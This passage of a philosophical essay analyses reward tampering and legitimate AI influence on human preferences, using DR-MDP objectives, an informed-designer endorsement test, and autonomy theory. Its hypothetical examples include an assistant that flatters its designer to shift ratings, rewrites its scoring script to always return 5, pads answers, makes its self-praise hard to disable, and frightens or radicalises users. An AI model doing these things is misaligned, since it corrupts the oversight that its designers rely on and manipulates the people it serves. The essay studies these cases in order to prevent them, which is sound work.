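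The DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues represents such changes explicitly. Besides the usual states S and actions A, it has a set Θ of cognitive states. A cognitive state θ includes whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The transition rule

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

gives the probability that the AI's action a turns the present situation s and cognitive state θ into s′ and θ′. Two cognitive states can evaluate the same event differently, so "maximize the person's reward" is an incomplete instruction until somebody specifies which θ does the evaluating. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of completing it.

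| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time Reward | The person as they are at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final Reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores what they wanted before |
| Initial Reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural Shifts Reward | The person as they would have been without the AI | Gives no credit for improving on that course |
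| Constrained Real-time Reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic Reward | The person at each step, with no planning ahead | Can favour immediate rewards such as clickbait |
| Privileged Reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | One objection can block an improvement |

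**Privileged Reward** is the closest to the endorsement test. It selects one cognitive state, θ*, and maximizes

E[ Σ_t R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) ]

The person need not be able to reach θ*. Carroll and colleagues give Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as an example. A designer could set θ* to the informed designer.

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energized she wants them even for times when she will be tired. The best policy is to nudge her if θ* is energized Diana and to leave her alone if θ* is tired Diana. Carroll and colleagues see a case for treating energized Diana as her "higher self", but also a risk of paternalism. The objective works well when somebody has chosen the right judge. If the judge is the version of Bob who already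 believes conspiracy theories, the best policy is more of the influence that led him to believe them.

Even with the right judge, Privileged Reward differs from the endorsement test. R_θ* evaluates events in the world and the AI's actions, but unlike the endorsement test, it doesn't directly evaluate the change from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that reward functions that evaluate such changes might better capture the legitimacy of influence.

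**Natural Shifts Reward** uses the versions of the person who would have existed without the AI:

E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) ]

At each step, Natural Shifts averages over the cognitive states the person might have reached by then if the AI had done nothing. It resembles the counterfactual agent, with inaction as the default policy. It would work well for a music service that people use from childhood, because it follows the taste each person would have developed anyway, whereas Initial Reward would judge recommendations to an adult by that person's taste at age ten.

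Natural Shifts does worse with Charlie, who wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for. Carroll and colleagues give his AI the option of frightening him about dehydration until he aims for three, so that he drinks two. By his original standard, this raises his reward from −1 to 0. He would have kept that standard without the AI, so under Natural Shifts, frightening him is the better policy. The frightened Charlie rates the same result at −5, because he now worries about water and still misses his target. Carroll and colleagues call the example somewhat implausible and mark the policy as hard to assess, but an informed Charlie could easily object to being scared into drinking more.

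**ParetoUD** tries to avoid choosing a judge. The letters "UD" stand for unambiguous desirability, and a policy π has this property if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

Here EU_θ is the total reward the person would expect when judging from cognitive state θ, and Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could reach under some policy of the AI. ParetoUD selects a passing policy for which any other passing policy that does better for one θ does worse for another.

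ParetoUD handles clickbait correctly. In Carroll and colleagues' version, clickbait pleases readers at first but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. A disillusioned reader prefers ordinary news, so ParetoUD doesn't allow the clickbait. It is much more restrictive in Diana's case, because tired Diana's objection rules out every nudge, so the trainer will never get her off the couch even if she installed it for that purpose.

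Another problem with the unanimity rule is that a version of the person who would exist only after severe manipulation can veto a policy that involves no manipulation, because Θ includes every state the AI could produce. Suppose an assistant could, in principle, turn a rater into someone who hates accurate answers. That possible rater would object to more accurate answers, so ParetoUD would rule them out. A more capable AI could produce more such versions of a person, so ParetoUD would tend to permit less as AI improves.

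ParetoUD can also be too permissive. In Carroll and colleagues' results, it recommends frightening Charlie. Each version of Charlie compares two courses of action using his own reward function, which already includes his level of worry. The worry counts equally on both sides and cancels out, so every version agrees that drinking two units is better than drinking one. Only an objective that compares Charlie's evaluations before and after the change, as Real-time Reward does, could account for the harm of becoming more anxious. Real-time Reward recommends leaving him alone here, but it also recommends converting Bob.

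Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their evidence is a small set of invented problems, and they acknowledge that readers may disagree about which policies are acceptable. Such examples can show that an objective sometimes fails, but not how often it would fail in a real product. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every reward function the person could have and how its actions would change them, which a real system would have to learn. The problems they find therefore don't come from missing information about preferences.

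### Who controls the change?

Nora Ammann, whose work on legitimate value change Carroll and colleagues cite, proposes that a change in someone's values is legitimate to the extent that the person determines the process themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. This criterion doesn't compare versions of the person. Ammann contrasts a man who suspects he is missing something in jazz, and listens for weeks until he loves it, with a woman who comes to love jazz because a cult has used psychological pressure and drugs on her. Both end up with the same taste, but only the man controlled how he acquired it.

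This is a test of process, like the endorsement test, and it handles the cult case well. It also explains why some cases feel mixed. If a recommendation system keeps showing someone videos about jazz until they become obsessed, they have more control than the cult member but less than the man who set out to listen to jazz. Ammann presents self-determination as a starting point for an account of legitimacy, and accepts that legitimacy may come in degrees.

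*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, similarly separates distorted values from "genuine moral learning", in which a user reflects on the AI's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it represents their own values. Under the study's rules for classifying conversations, a user can change position completely and still count as having learned. The rules also allow a change that follows naturally when the AI corrects a factual misunderstanding. The user's feeling of authenticity would be weak evidence by itself, for the reason Christman gave about conditioning, but the rules also require reflection.

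Self-determination is less suitable as a test of reward tampering. It doesn't cover an assistant that rewrites its scoring script, since nobody's values change. It can also count influence as legitimate when that influence ruins the reward. For example, a rater who enjoys compliments might ask the assistant for more of them, free to stop at any time, and after a few months give friendly answers higher marks than correct ones. The rater chose this process and controlled it throughout, so it largely satisfies Ammann's criterion, but the designer would reject it because they need accurate ratings.

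### Combining several limits

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on the DR-MDP and object that ParetoUD is too cautious. They point out that inaction always passes ParetoUD, so the criterion would probably recommend it in many real situations. They propose that an AI should try to improve a person's well-being within several limits on how it changes the person.

One of these limits is "reflective endorsement". Let τ be everything that happens during the interaction and θ_T the person's preferences at the end. Kanwal and Tran require

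D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is when they look back, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers tolerate. This correctly allows for a difficult course that a student resents at first and later values. But despite its name, it is almost the reverse of the endorsement test. It consults the actual person after the influence, not an informed version from before it, so an assistant could satisfy it by talking a designer into lower standards.

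Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits. "Bounded influence" restricts how far the person's preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy, both at each step and in total. The total limit addresses gradual influence, since many small shifts can reach it even if no single one is objectionable. "Epistemic integrity" says that the AI should not, in expectation, increase the factual errors in beliefs that shape the person's preferences.

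These limits catch a good deal of manipulation, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its legitimacy. A thorough course in checking citations might change how a rater judges answers far more than a little flattery would. Kanwal and Tran can accommodate the course by choosing a different baseline, and they suggest comparing an educational AI with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, as in addiction. The formulas don't determine the baseline or the tolerances, so whoever chooses them has to decide which changes are acceptable.

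### What the endorsement test gains and what it costs

Each of these alternatives fixes in advance which features of an influence matter. An agent can then do damage without changing those features. The interrogation satisfies uninfluenceability and Charlie's fright satisfies ParetoUD, because neither condition covers what it is like to undergo the process. The informed designer considers the whole mechanism, so they can reject an influence for a reason nobody thought of when the agent was built.

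The endorsement test also allows beneficial influence. The office assistant's designer can endorse a bug report without having included it in a default policy, and a good lesson for raters even if some badly manipulated rater would have objected. Carroll and colleagues represent Diana's trainer and Bob's conspiracy videos with the same DR-MDP, but the test can distinguish them because an informed designer would know that one AI is encouraging exercise and the other is spreading false beliefs.

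The drawback is that this designer doesn't exist. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to find out what a person truly wants. Researchers could correct actual people's feedback for bias and ignorance, but this requires an accurate model of human error, and there are proofs that such a model can't in general be learned from behaviour. Alternatively, they could put someone in a position to judge perfectly, which Carroll and colleagues regard as unrealistic. The endorsement test requires less, because a verdict on one influence is much simpler than a complete reward function, but some influences would still be too complex for any actual designer to understand fully.

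The alternatives also depend on human judgment, since somebody has to choose the default policy, the privileged version of the person or the limits on change. Armstrong and colleagues admit that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so their conditions require designers to settle much beforehand. But once designers have made these choices, they can build the result into an agent and run it, as Armstrong and colleagues did in their gridworld. The endorsement test requires a new verdict each time an agent finds a new mechanism, from someone who understands that mechanism better than the actual designer does.

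## Is the criterion circular?

To get a fully informed designer, we start with the actual designer and teach them about the mechanism. But teaching is one of the influences the test is meant to judge, so the test looks circular. The charge of circularity can also mean that the test may get the order of explanation backwards, or that a bad method of informing the designer could produce a designer who approves of that method. It helps to separate these three objections, because answering one often doesn't answer the others.

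### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. *The Euthyphro Dilemma* (Walden, 2015) extends the question to any property and any group of judges. When the office assistant reports a bug in its scoring script, does the informed designer endorse the report because it is legitimate, or is the report legitimate because the designer would endorse it?

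The formula is compatible with both answers because "if and only if" guarantees that legitimacy and endorsement always go together but doesn't determine which explains the other. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, illustrates the difference with two statements from the philosopher Crispin Wright. A thing is square if and only if it looks square to normal people in normal conditions, and a thing is red if and only if it looks red to them. Even if both are true, our judgments about squares seem only to reflect shapes that things already have, whereas our judgments about red may determine which things count as red. Philosophers call a property response-dependent if it consists in a tendency to produce a certain response in us, as redness may.

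If legitimacy is like squareness, the informed designer detects a fact that was already there, and the test doesn't specify what that fact is. If legitimacy is like redness, the designer's verdict makes the influence legitimate. The designer has reasons for endorsing the bug report, even though this way of making influence legitimate can seem as arbitrary as the gods making cruelty pious by loving it. The report is accurate, and the assistant sent it openly and left the repair to someone else. None of these reasons includes the idea of legitimacy. Marko Jurjako's *Normative reasons from a naturalistic point of view* (2024) treats reasons for action in a similar way. Facts that don't depend on anybody's responses can give us reasons, but they count as reasons because of how a rational person would respond to them.

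This answer works only if we ask the designer whether they want the assistant to affect its reward in this way, and they answer from what they want the reward process to do. If we instead asked, "Is this influence legitimate?" and defined legitimacy by their answer, an informed designer would get stuck. Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) illustrates the problem with someone who has full information and wonders whether pleasure is good, where "good" means whatever they would believe to be good if they had full information. They already have the information, so the definition gives them no help in deciding what to believe. Yates similarly distinguishes between defining the good as what suitable people would approve of, which explains "good" in other terms, and defining it as what they would judge to be good, which does not.

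David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises a harder problem. If the designer's verdict makes an influence legitimate, it is unclear why we should consult an informed designer instead of the actual one. Checking that your watch has a charged battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading made it that time, whatever it showed would be right, and you would have no such reason to check. Similarly, we can't say that informed verdicts are more accurate, because that assumes a fact, independent of the verdicts, for them to be accurate about. We could say that they fit our intuitions better, but Enoch thinks a theory needs some further rationale, or the idealization is just an ad hoc repair.

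Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies on behalf of people who think that a person's informed desires determine what is good for them. Sobel's example is a test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers have the taster cleanse their palate between flavours, and they vary the order so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't always affect the same one. They don't need to know in advance which flavour is the taster's favourite. The precautions make sense because they ensure that the taster responds to the ice cream as it really is, and a desire based on a mistake is, in a sense, a desire for something else.

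The same point applies to a designer who approves of a new script because they think it fixes a bug, when it always returns a 5. They approved of the script they imagined, so we have good reason to consult them after they learn what the real one does. This reason doesn't presuppose any fact about legitimacy. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply seems right about information, but the endorsement test also needs a designer who can reflect properly. Christman's conditioned person could know all the facts and still approve, so we need a reason other than missing information to exclude a conditioned designer's verdict.

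According to Sobel, Enoch concedes that the argument has less force against revisionary accounts, which propose a better concept instead of describing the one people already have. The endorsement test can be revisionary, since its purpose is to help designers, not to record how people use the word "tampering". A designer could exclude conditioned judges simply because their approval would be useless for running a reward process, though someone would still have to decide which other conditions make a judge useless.

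### Who has taken the course?

The more serious circularity concerns how the designer becomes informed. Suppose the office assistant offers its designer, who also rates some of its answers, a month-long course on good writing. The course uses fair examples and contains nothing false. Designers who take it come to prefer plain prose, which the assistant happens to write well, and are glad they took it. Designers who only read an accurate description of the course, including its effect on ratings, reject it as a way of getting the rater to favor the assistant's answers.

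The informing procedure may need to include the course itself, because someone who has never felt the difference between two styles of prose may not fully understand what the course does. But the procedure also mustn't manipulate the designer. A natural rule is to use every legitimate way of teaching the designer about the influence, and no others.

Under this rule, the test has two solutions, and we can't use the definition to choose between them. If the course is legitimate, the procedure includes it, and the tutored designer endorses it, which makes it legitimate. If the course isn't legitimate, the procedure leaves it out, and the untutored designer rejects it, which makes it illegitimate.

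We can write this as an equation. Let L be 1 if an influence is legitimate and 0 if it isn't, and let f(L) be the result of the test when we assume L in setting up the informing procedure. A consistent answer has to satisfy

f(L) = L

For the writing course, f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0, so there are two consistent answers. Other influences can have one or none.

| Influence | Result if we assume it is legitimate | Result if we assume it isn't | Consistent answers |
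| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A course on good writing | Legitimate | Not legitimate | Two |
| A script that always returns a 5 | Not legitimate | Not legitimate | One: not legitimate |
| A course on how tutors mislead people | Not legitimate | Legitimate | None |

In the last case, designers who take the course conclude that an AI should never teach the person who rates it, so they reject the course. Designers who haven't taken it think it sounds like a useful safeguard and endorse it. The test therefore returns the opposite of whichever answer we assume.

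Rewriting the script causes no trouble because it doesn't change the designer's standards, so the same person judges it whether or not we start by assuming that it is legitimate. The circularity therefore affects only influences that change what the judge approves of, which are also the cases in which designers most need a test.

Carlsmith describes a case with the same structure, in which a novel contains no falsehoods or outright errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. You think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. Now you might call that brainwashing, but after reading the novel you would think it had shown you a more compelling way to live. Your idealized self's verdict may therefore depend on whether that self has read the novel.

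To tell insight from brainwashing, Carlsmith considers distrusting any method of persuasion that would have worked whatever its content. This rule would catch a speaker who can convince you of anything, but it would not catch the novel or the writing course, which work because of their content. The rule may also be too strict, since people become attached to whichever town they grow up in.

Sobel mentions an old difficulty with avoiding the choice by giving the designer both points of view. Nobody can experience every first kiss they might have had, because after several kisses they can no longer experience one as someone who has never been kissed. Similarly, a designer who has taken the writing course can remember preferring elaborate prose but can't judge the course as someone who still prefers it.

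Not every circular definition has this problem. In "a thing is good if and only if suitable people would judge it to be good", the word "good" appears on both sides, but as Yates explains, on the right it is part of a description of what people would think. We could in principle find out what they would think without first settling what is good. Yates contrasts this with a theory on which you have a belief if and only if a suitable interpreter would attribute it to you. The interpreter's own thoughts have content too, so the theory presupposes the sort of fact it is supposed to explain. The endorsement test has this deeper circularity if its procedure uses only legitimate teaching, because we need to know whether the course is legitimate before we know which designer to consult.

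### Why self-approval proves little

Perhaps we can choose between the two designers by finding the right informing procedure. Carlsmith examines the same problem for the much broader theory that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of them would value. The idealization might involve full information, calm reflection or a long debate among copies of the person. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide which idealization counts and finds problems with all of them.

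One option is to choose a procedure without referring to the person's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because once you have it, there is nothing more to learn about the world. But a being that could hold so much information would be very unlike you. Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of tiny mirror-like machines computing something that no human can understand. It isn't obvious that the ordinary Carlsmith should defer to galaxy Joe.

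Information also doesn't determine how to weigh conflicting aims. A designer could know everything about the effects of plain and elegant prose and still have to decide how much each matters. Their decision might also depend on the order in which they learned the facts. We could specify the procedure further by requiring empathy, vivid imagination or a calm mood, but Carlsmith points out that each requirement brings in a value judgment. Requiring a calm mood, for example, assumes that we should trust the designer's calm verdict over their angry one.

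Alternatively, we could rely on the person's actual attitudes to the procedure. For a designer, this would mean following the briefing instructions they wrote before training. But the designer may have conflicting views on how they should be briefed. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to settle the matter by a vote, using the best voting procedure. It is also unclear why someone's preferences about procedures should take priority over everything else they care about.

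Those preferences can also be wrong. Some people would choose a procedure that kept them permanently ignorant, or would agree to look at a pattern that reprogrammed them. If a designer discovered that their chosen briefing would make them stop caring whether the assistant's answers were true, they would have good reason to doubt the briefing. A rule that treats the original instructions as final gives them no way to act on that doubt.

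The remaining option is to use the procedure that the person would choose if they were idealized. But then we have to say which procedure idealizes them. If we name another one, the same question arises about that one, and so on forever. If we say that the procedure has to choose itself, a great many procedures qualify, and Carlsmith concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap". Suppose a procedure gives the designer new standards. The designer approves of the procedure because, by those standards, acquiring them was an improvement. Brainwashing can produce this approval as easily as good teaching can.

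Graduates' approval of a course can't distinguish a good course from a bad one that wins them over. The graduates of the writing course approve of it, but graduates of a course that taught designers to trust any confident answer might approve of theirs too. Requiring approval does rule out procedures that people later wish they had avoided, such as the course on misleading tutors.

Carlsmith also looks for a compromise, such as ten copies of you thinking for a thousand years and checking every step. But any stopping point seems arbitrary, because more copies or more time might reveal a mistake.

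The endorsement test is in a somewhat better position than the theory Carlsmith criticizes. Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written into a particular slot. We could make Clippy much better informed and check that its goal hadn't changed. People have no such slot, so on the theory Carlsmith criticizes, their values have to come from the output of the idealization. A designer is somewhere in between, because they usually have some purpose for the reward process before training starts. If that purpose is to reward accurate answers, we can reject any briefing that makes them stop caring about accuracy. This excludes the course in trusting confident answers, but not the course in plain prose, because the designer's original purpose didn't cover style.

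### Breaking the circle

The simplest reply is to describe the informing procedure without using the word "legitimate" or any disguised version of it. For example, an independent programmer might explain the influence to the designer for two hours, with the code and training logs at hand, and the designer might decide the next morning. The briefing would include nothing the assistant has written or taught. We can check whether a briefing meets this description without knowing which influences are legitimate.

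This solves the tutoring problem. The same untutored designer judges the writing course whatever we assume about it, so f(1) and f(0) are equal and the only answer is to reject the course. Yates discusses a similar requirement for response-dependent properties, which is that we not define normal conditions as whatever conditions lead people to judge correctly. Otherwise almost anything could pass as response-dependent, including squareness. Specifying a briefing "by legitimate means" breaks this rule, while specifying a two-hour briefing with the training logs follows it.

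Self-ratification is not a problem either, because the procedure doesn't get its authority from approving of itself, but we do have to justify the procedure in some other way. Sobel's argument supports including the code and the logs, since they show the designer what the influence is, but it doesn't obviously support the night's sleep or the ban on the assistant's own material. A neutral description also doesn't guarantee a good briefing, because the programmer might be charming enough to get designers to approve of anything the programmer explains.

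The ban also means that the designer will reject an excellent course if only people who have taken it can appreciate it. That may be acceptable for a reward process, because wrongly rejecting a good course means missing some improvement in the designer's ratings, while wrongly accepting a bad one may leave the designer unable to notice the mistake.

A less rigid reply is to build the procedure in steps. The designer starts with a method they accept outright, such as reading an accurate description and discussing it with colleagues. They use it to decide whether to add another method, perhaps consulting an outside expert, and then use both to decide on the next. A commenter on Carlsmith's post suggests "baby steps" like these as a way to avoid procedures justified only by their own approval, and Carlsmith agrees that it is reasonable to defer to the result.

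This is a good answer to self-ratification, because each new method needs the approval of somebody it hasn't yet affected. A designer who hadn't been brainwashed would have to approve the brainwashing. The approach also gives the tutoring problem a definite starting point, the untutored designer. That designer rejects the writing course at first, but might approve a short reading list on style, find it persuasive, and approve the course a month later. The steps alone don't show whether the designer has learned something or has drifted.

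A later designer may also want to remove a method that an earlier one added. If they can, the process may never settle, but if they can't, early mistakes become permanent. The commenter admits that the approach soon stops being useful after fixing the most obvious problems, and that even the simplest steps involve value judgments. The approach also doesn't protect against someone manipulating the designer before the first step.

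Walden takes a more favourable view of procedures that have to go on indefinitely, and suggests that a property such as justice could be the outcome of one. Justice would then depend on people's attitudes, but no particular stage of their thinking would fix it, so neither of Socrates' alternatives in the Euthyphro would describe it. Legitimacy might be like this, with each generation of designers improving on the last one's understanding. But a designer who has to decide whether to approve an update this week would need to act on a provisional verdict.

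### Living with the circle

We could instead treat the test as evidence of legitimacy, not as its definition. Legitimacy, like squareness, would then not depend on the designer's verdict. Enoch's question would have an easy answer, because we would inform the designer to make their verdict more accurate. The tutored and untutored designers disagree, so at most one of them would be right. Self-approval would be weak evidence, since an unreliable designer could approve of themselves too.

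This reply answers all three complaints, but it assumes that some other account of legitimacy exists. Part of such an account is already available. Designers can often check whether an influence moves the observed reward closer to the intended reward or further from it. They could test ways of briefing people against cases with known answers, such as scripts with planted faults, and use the most reliable briefing for new cases.

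Carlsmith considers a similar suggestion, that we should reason about values in whatever way works best on subjects with right answers. Carlsmith asks why methods that suit physics should also suit values, if there is no independent truth about values to find. The objection is weak when a designer is checking a scoring script, because the designer can compare the actual score with the intended one. It is much stronger when an influence changes what the designer intends, as the writing course does. Even without this objection, the case of the forceful interrogation shows that accuracy can't be the whole account.

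The last reply is that the definition is circular but not useless. "A thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions" uses "red" to define "red", but we can still learn from it that colour depends on vision, and whose vision and which conditions count. As Yates notes, a definition like this can show how concepts are related without reducing one to another.

Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, uses the comparison with colour to answer a charge of vicious circularity. He separates the question of what a thing is from the question of how we find out about it. Even if being green just is looking green to ordinary people in normal light, we only have to look at a lettuce in normal light to find out whether it is green. His earlier book describes a person who sees a BMW under orange light and is inclined to call it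 blue, but withholds judgment when she realizes that the light is abnormal. Even if colour depends on how things look to people, it makes sense for her to look again in normal light, because her response in those conditions settles what colour the car is.

This is a good reply to Enoch. An idealization can be worthwhile without an independent fact to track, as long as it separates how things seem from how they are. The actual designer can be wrong about a script, just as someone looking at the BMW under orange light can be wrong about its colour.

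The comparison has limits. The encyclopedia article *Response-Dependence Theories* describes the philosopher Mark Johnston's worry that if being red is just a tendency to look red, we may no longer be able to say that a thing looks red because it is red. This loss is small for the endorsement test. We might have to stop saying that the designer endorsed the bug report because it was legitimate, but we can still say that they endorsed it because it was accurate and open. Jaffro, in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, points out that a moral response differs from seeing a colour because a responsible person weighs many considerations. A designer does this too when balancing accurate ratings against the comfort of nervous users.

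In *Why Endorse Response-Dependent Theories?*, Sun (2026) worries that making a concept depend on our responses can remove the reason for having it. Sun's main example is moral reasons. If we use the concept of a moral reason to describe things that matter regardless of what we care about, a revised version that depends on what we care about seems pointless. This objection does little to weaken the endorsement test. We want a concept of reward tampering in order to protect what the designer is trying to do, so we should expect the concept to depend on the designer.

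The more serious difference between colour and legitimacy is in the viewing conditions. Suppose a lamp's light is white if and only if it looks white to people whose eyes have adapted to white light. Someone who has sat under an orange lamp long enough may see its light as roughly white. If we assume that the light is white, that person is a suitable judge and calls it white. If we assume that it isn't, we consult someone who has just come in from daylight, and they call it orange. Each assumption confirms itself, as in the tutoring problem. We avoid this with real colours by choosing daylight as the standard, because we can identify daylight without deciding what colour anything is. Jurjako's book suggests a reason for choosing daylight, which is that colour vision evolved to help animals recognize things such as food and mates, and it does this most reliably by day.

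Designers have no standard way of being informed, because no similar history has produced one. The comparison with colour therefore answers Enoch, but the tutoring problem and self-ratification remain until somebody chooses a procedure for informing them and describes it in neutral terms. Carlsmith ends by arguing that people have to decide for themselves which of their hypothetical selves to treat as authorities, and that no fact about those selves can settle the choice.

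## What if the designer has already been manipulated?

Even a neutral briefing is given to an actual person, whose judgment the AI may already have influenced. Suppose the office assistant has flattered its designer for a year, and the designer, who rates some of its answers, now thinks good answers are agreeable ones. An independent programmer spends two hours explaining how this happened. The designer understands all of it but still approves of the change, saying the assistant taught them to value courtesy.

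When we judge this week's compliment, the baseline designer has already been influenced by fifty-one weeks of compliments, and the test returns "endorse" even though the briefing is accurate. Philosophers of autonomy have argued for decades about people in this position and what they might need besides information.

### Learning where a desire came from

Robert Young's test, from *Autonomy and Socialization* (1980), relies heavily on information. Under this test, once people learn how they acquired a desire, they can either free themselves of it or continue to identify with it, in which case it is their own.

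The test works well for desires that rest on a mistake. Suppose a rater prefers long answers because they seem thorough, and then learns that the assistant started padding its answers after training rewarded length. Most raters would be annoyed and start marking down padded answers.

Christman objects in *Autonomy and Personal History* that severe conditioning can survive such knowledge. The objection has force because Young's test requires a person to respond to a fact as well as learn it, and conditioning can affect the response. If the flattered designer has also come to believe that only insecure people complain about flattery, a briefing about flattery will seem to them like another complaint from an insecure person.

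Checking whether a designer's attitudes fit together may not reveal manipulation. Some philosophers hold that people are autonomous when their desires, standards and highest principles fit together. Christman replies that manipulation can produce a perfectly coherent set of desires, and that a severely conditioned person might build a whole life around what the brainwashers wanted. Similarly, a designer's taste for agreeable answers might match their rating guidelines and choice of raters because the assistant influenced all three.

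Christman's own test is whether the person would have resisted the desire's development. Critics reply that thorough manipulation also makes people approve of the process. Killmister illustrates this objection in *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation* with the example of Meredith, whose older partner says he would find her more attractive with larger breasts. She thinks it over and decides to have surgery. If Meredith has fully absorbed patriarchal norms of beauty, she may also endorse the upbringing that gave them to her.

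Killmister thinks the critics go too far. A partly indoctrinated person can still compare the suspect norms with the rest of her values. If indoctrination has shaped all her values, she has no truer self whose verdict we should prefer.

The endorsement test can still work when a designer is only partly indoctrinated. A designer who has learned to love agreeable answers may still care about correct invoices, and the programmer can show them agreeable answers that led to wrong invoices. Even total indoctrination is less hopeless for a designer than for Meredith. We don't need to find the designer's true self, because a project leaves records of its purpose, such as the original specification and promises to customers.

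Killmister sees a more serious gap in Christman's requirement that nothing inhibit reflection. Christman's examples of inhibiting factors include uncontrollable rage, hallucinogenic drugs and a lack of minimal education. He also mentions manipulation, but doesn't explain what counts as manipulation. The endorsement test can't use this requirement as it stands, because the test is supposed to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence.

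### Mele's criticisms

Mele points out that Christman's rationality condition applies only to the person's reflection on how a desire developed, so someone could meet it and still be irrational about the desire today. Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted the condition to cover present rationality too, which Mele called a step in a promising direction.

Mele's broader complaint is that a desire's origin is only part of what matters. *Beyond History* summarizes the point as saying that full autonomy also depends on how a person continues to hold an attitude and how it influences their behaviour. Suppose a designer chooses, with full understanding, to read the assistant's daily summary of its own performance. After a year, they can't judge an answer without the summary and can't give up the habit, even though they don't object to how it began.

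The endorsement test can handle this because the mechanism includes later effects. The briefing should tell the designer whether they could reverse the change. It should also distinguish feeling an influence from acting on it. Mele describes a sprinter who hears a shout at the starting line and briefly wants not to run. Spectators have played pranks on her before, so she has a policy of ignoring such shouts, and she runs. Mele doesn't think this passing desire undermines her autonomy. Likewise, a rater can enjoy a compliment and still score the answer from a checklist.

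Mele's best-known example, from the book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), concerns two philosophers. Ann gladly works very long hours. Beth wants a more rounded life, so the dean arranges for someone to alter her brain secretly, and afterwards her values match Ann's exactly. As Killmister explains, the two women are now psychological twins, so no theory that considers only their present psychology can find Ann autonomous and Beth not. Mele's solution is to examine history. An attitude undermines autonomy if it meets four conditions:

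1. It came from an outside force that bypassed the person's ability to reflect and evaluate.
2. The person is practically unable to get rid of it or weaken it.
3. The person did not arrange the bypassing.
4. The person has no other attitudes, now or earlier, that would support endorsing it, except ones that somebody installed in the same way.

Beth's satisfaction with her new values doesn't affect the result, so this sort of test is attractive when we suspect that manipulation produced the designer's approval. An investigator could ask whether the flattered designer's standards changed through any reasoning of their own, and could have them rate by the old guidelines for a month to see whether they still can.

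Killmister objects that too many influences count as threats to autonomy under Mele's conditions. Young children acquire their respect for evidence and reasons before they can evaluate it, and as adults they can't shed it. If they later endorse it, they rely on other attitudes acquired in the same way. So the upbringing that makes people capable of reflection would count as a threat to their autonomy. For a reward process, we can reduce this problem by examining only what has changed since the project began, but we can't require that all the designer's standards have survived independent reflection.

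In his work on moral responsibility, Mele considers a related choice between requiring that people have a certain kind of history and requiring only that they lack a certain kind. The second requirement is much easier to apply to designers. A reviewer can find a year of flattery in conversation logs, but nobody could document that a designer acquired all their standards properly.

In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele, Christman concedes that hypothetical tests are notoriously troublesome, because irrelevant accidents can affect what would have happened. The endorsement test has this problem too. Whether an imagined designer would have rejected the flattery might depend on whether they had read about a chatbot scam that morning.

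### Traps that people can see through

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) argues against defining manipulation as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defended such a definition, which covers influence that its victim is not aware of or could not easily become aware of. Klenk argues that it counts some influence that isn't manipulation and misses some that is. The endorsement test might suggest a similar definition because it gives understanding a central role.

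Much hidden influence is harmless, because people make many ordinary decisions through mental shortcuts they never notice. Some manipulation is also visible. An estate agent can fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies, and buyers can know why the smell is there and still feel at home. Another example is the "roach motel", web designers' term for a service that is tedious and confusing to cancel. Customers often see what the company is doing but still give up trying to cancel.

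Klenk also objects on moral grounds to the view that manipulation has to be hidden. On that view, exposing manipulation ends it, so the obvious remedy is to train potential victims to spot it. This shifts the burden from manipulators to their targets.

The endorsement test works well for the roach motel. A designer who learns that the assistant has made its weekly self-praise almost impossible to switch off can reject that arrangement, even though it was never a secret. Disclosure alone doesn't make an influence legitimate, because the designer still has to approve of it. The cookies are more worrying because they can make buyers like the house, rather than just wearing them down. If the assistant's charm affects the designer in the same way during the briefing, the designer may understand the charm and still be swayed by it.

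Klenk proposes defining manipulation by the influencer's indifference instead. On this view, influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and the method wasn't chosen in order to reveal reasons to the person. Klenk gives the example of software that tests two versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells more. If the winning page contains a trap for customers, nobody intended to trick them, but the page's owner didn't care how it worked.

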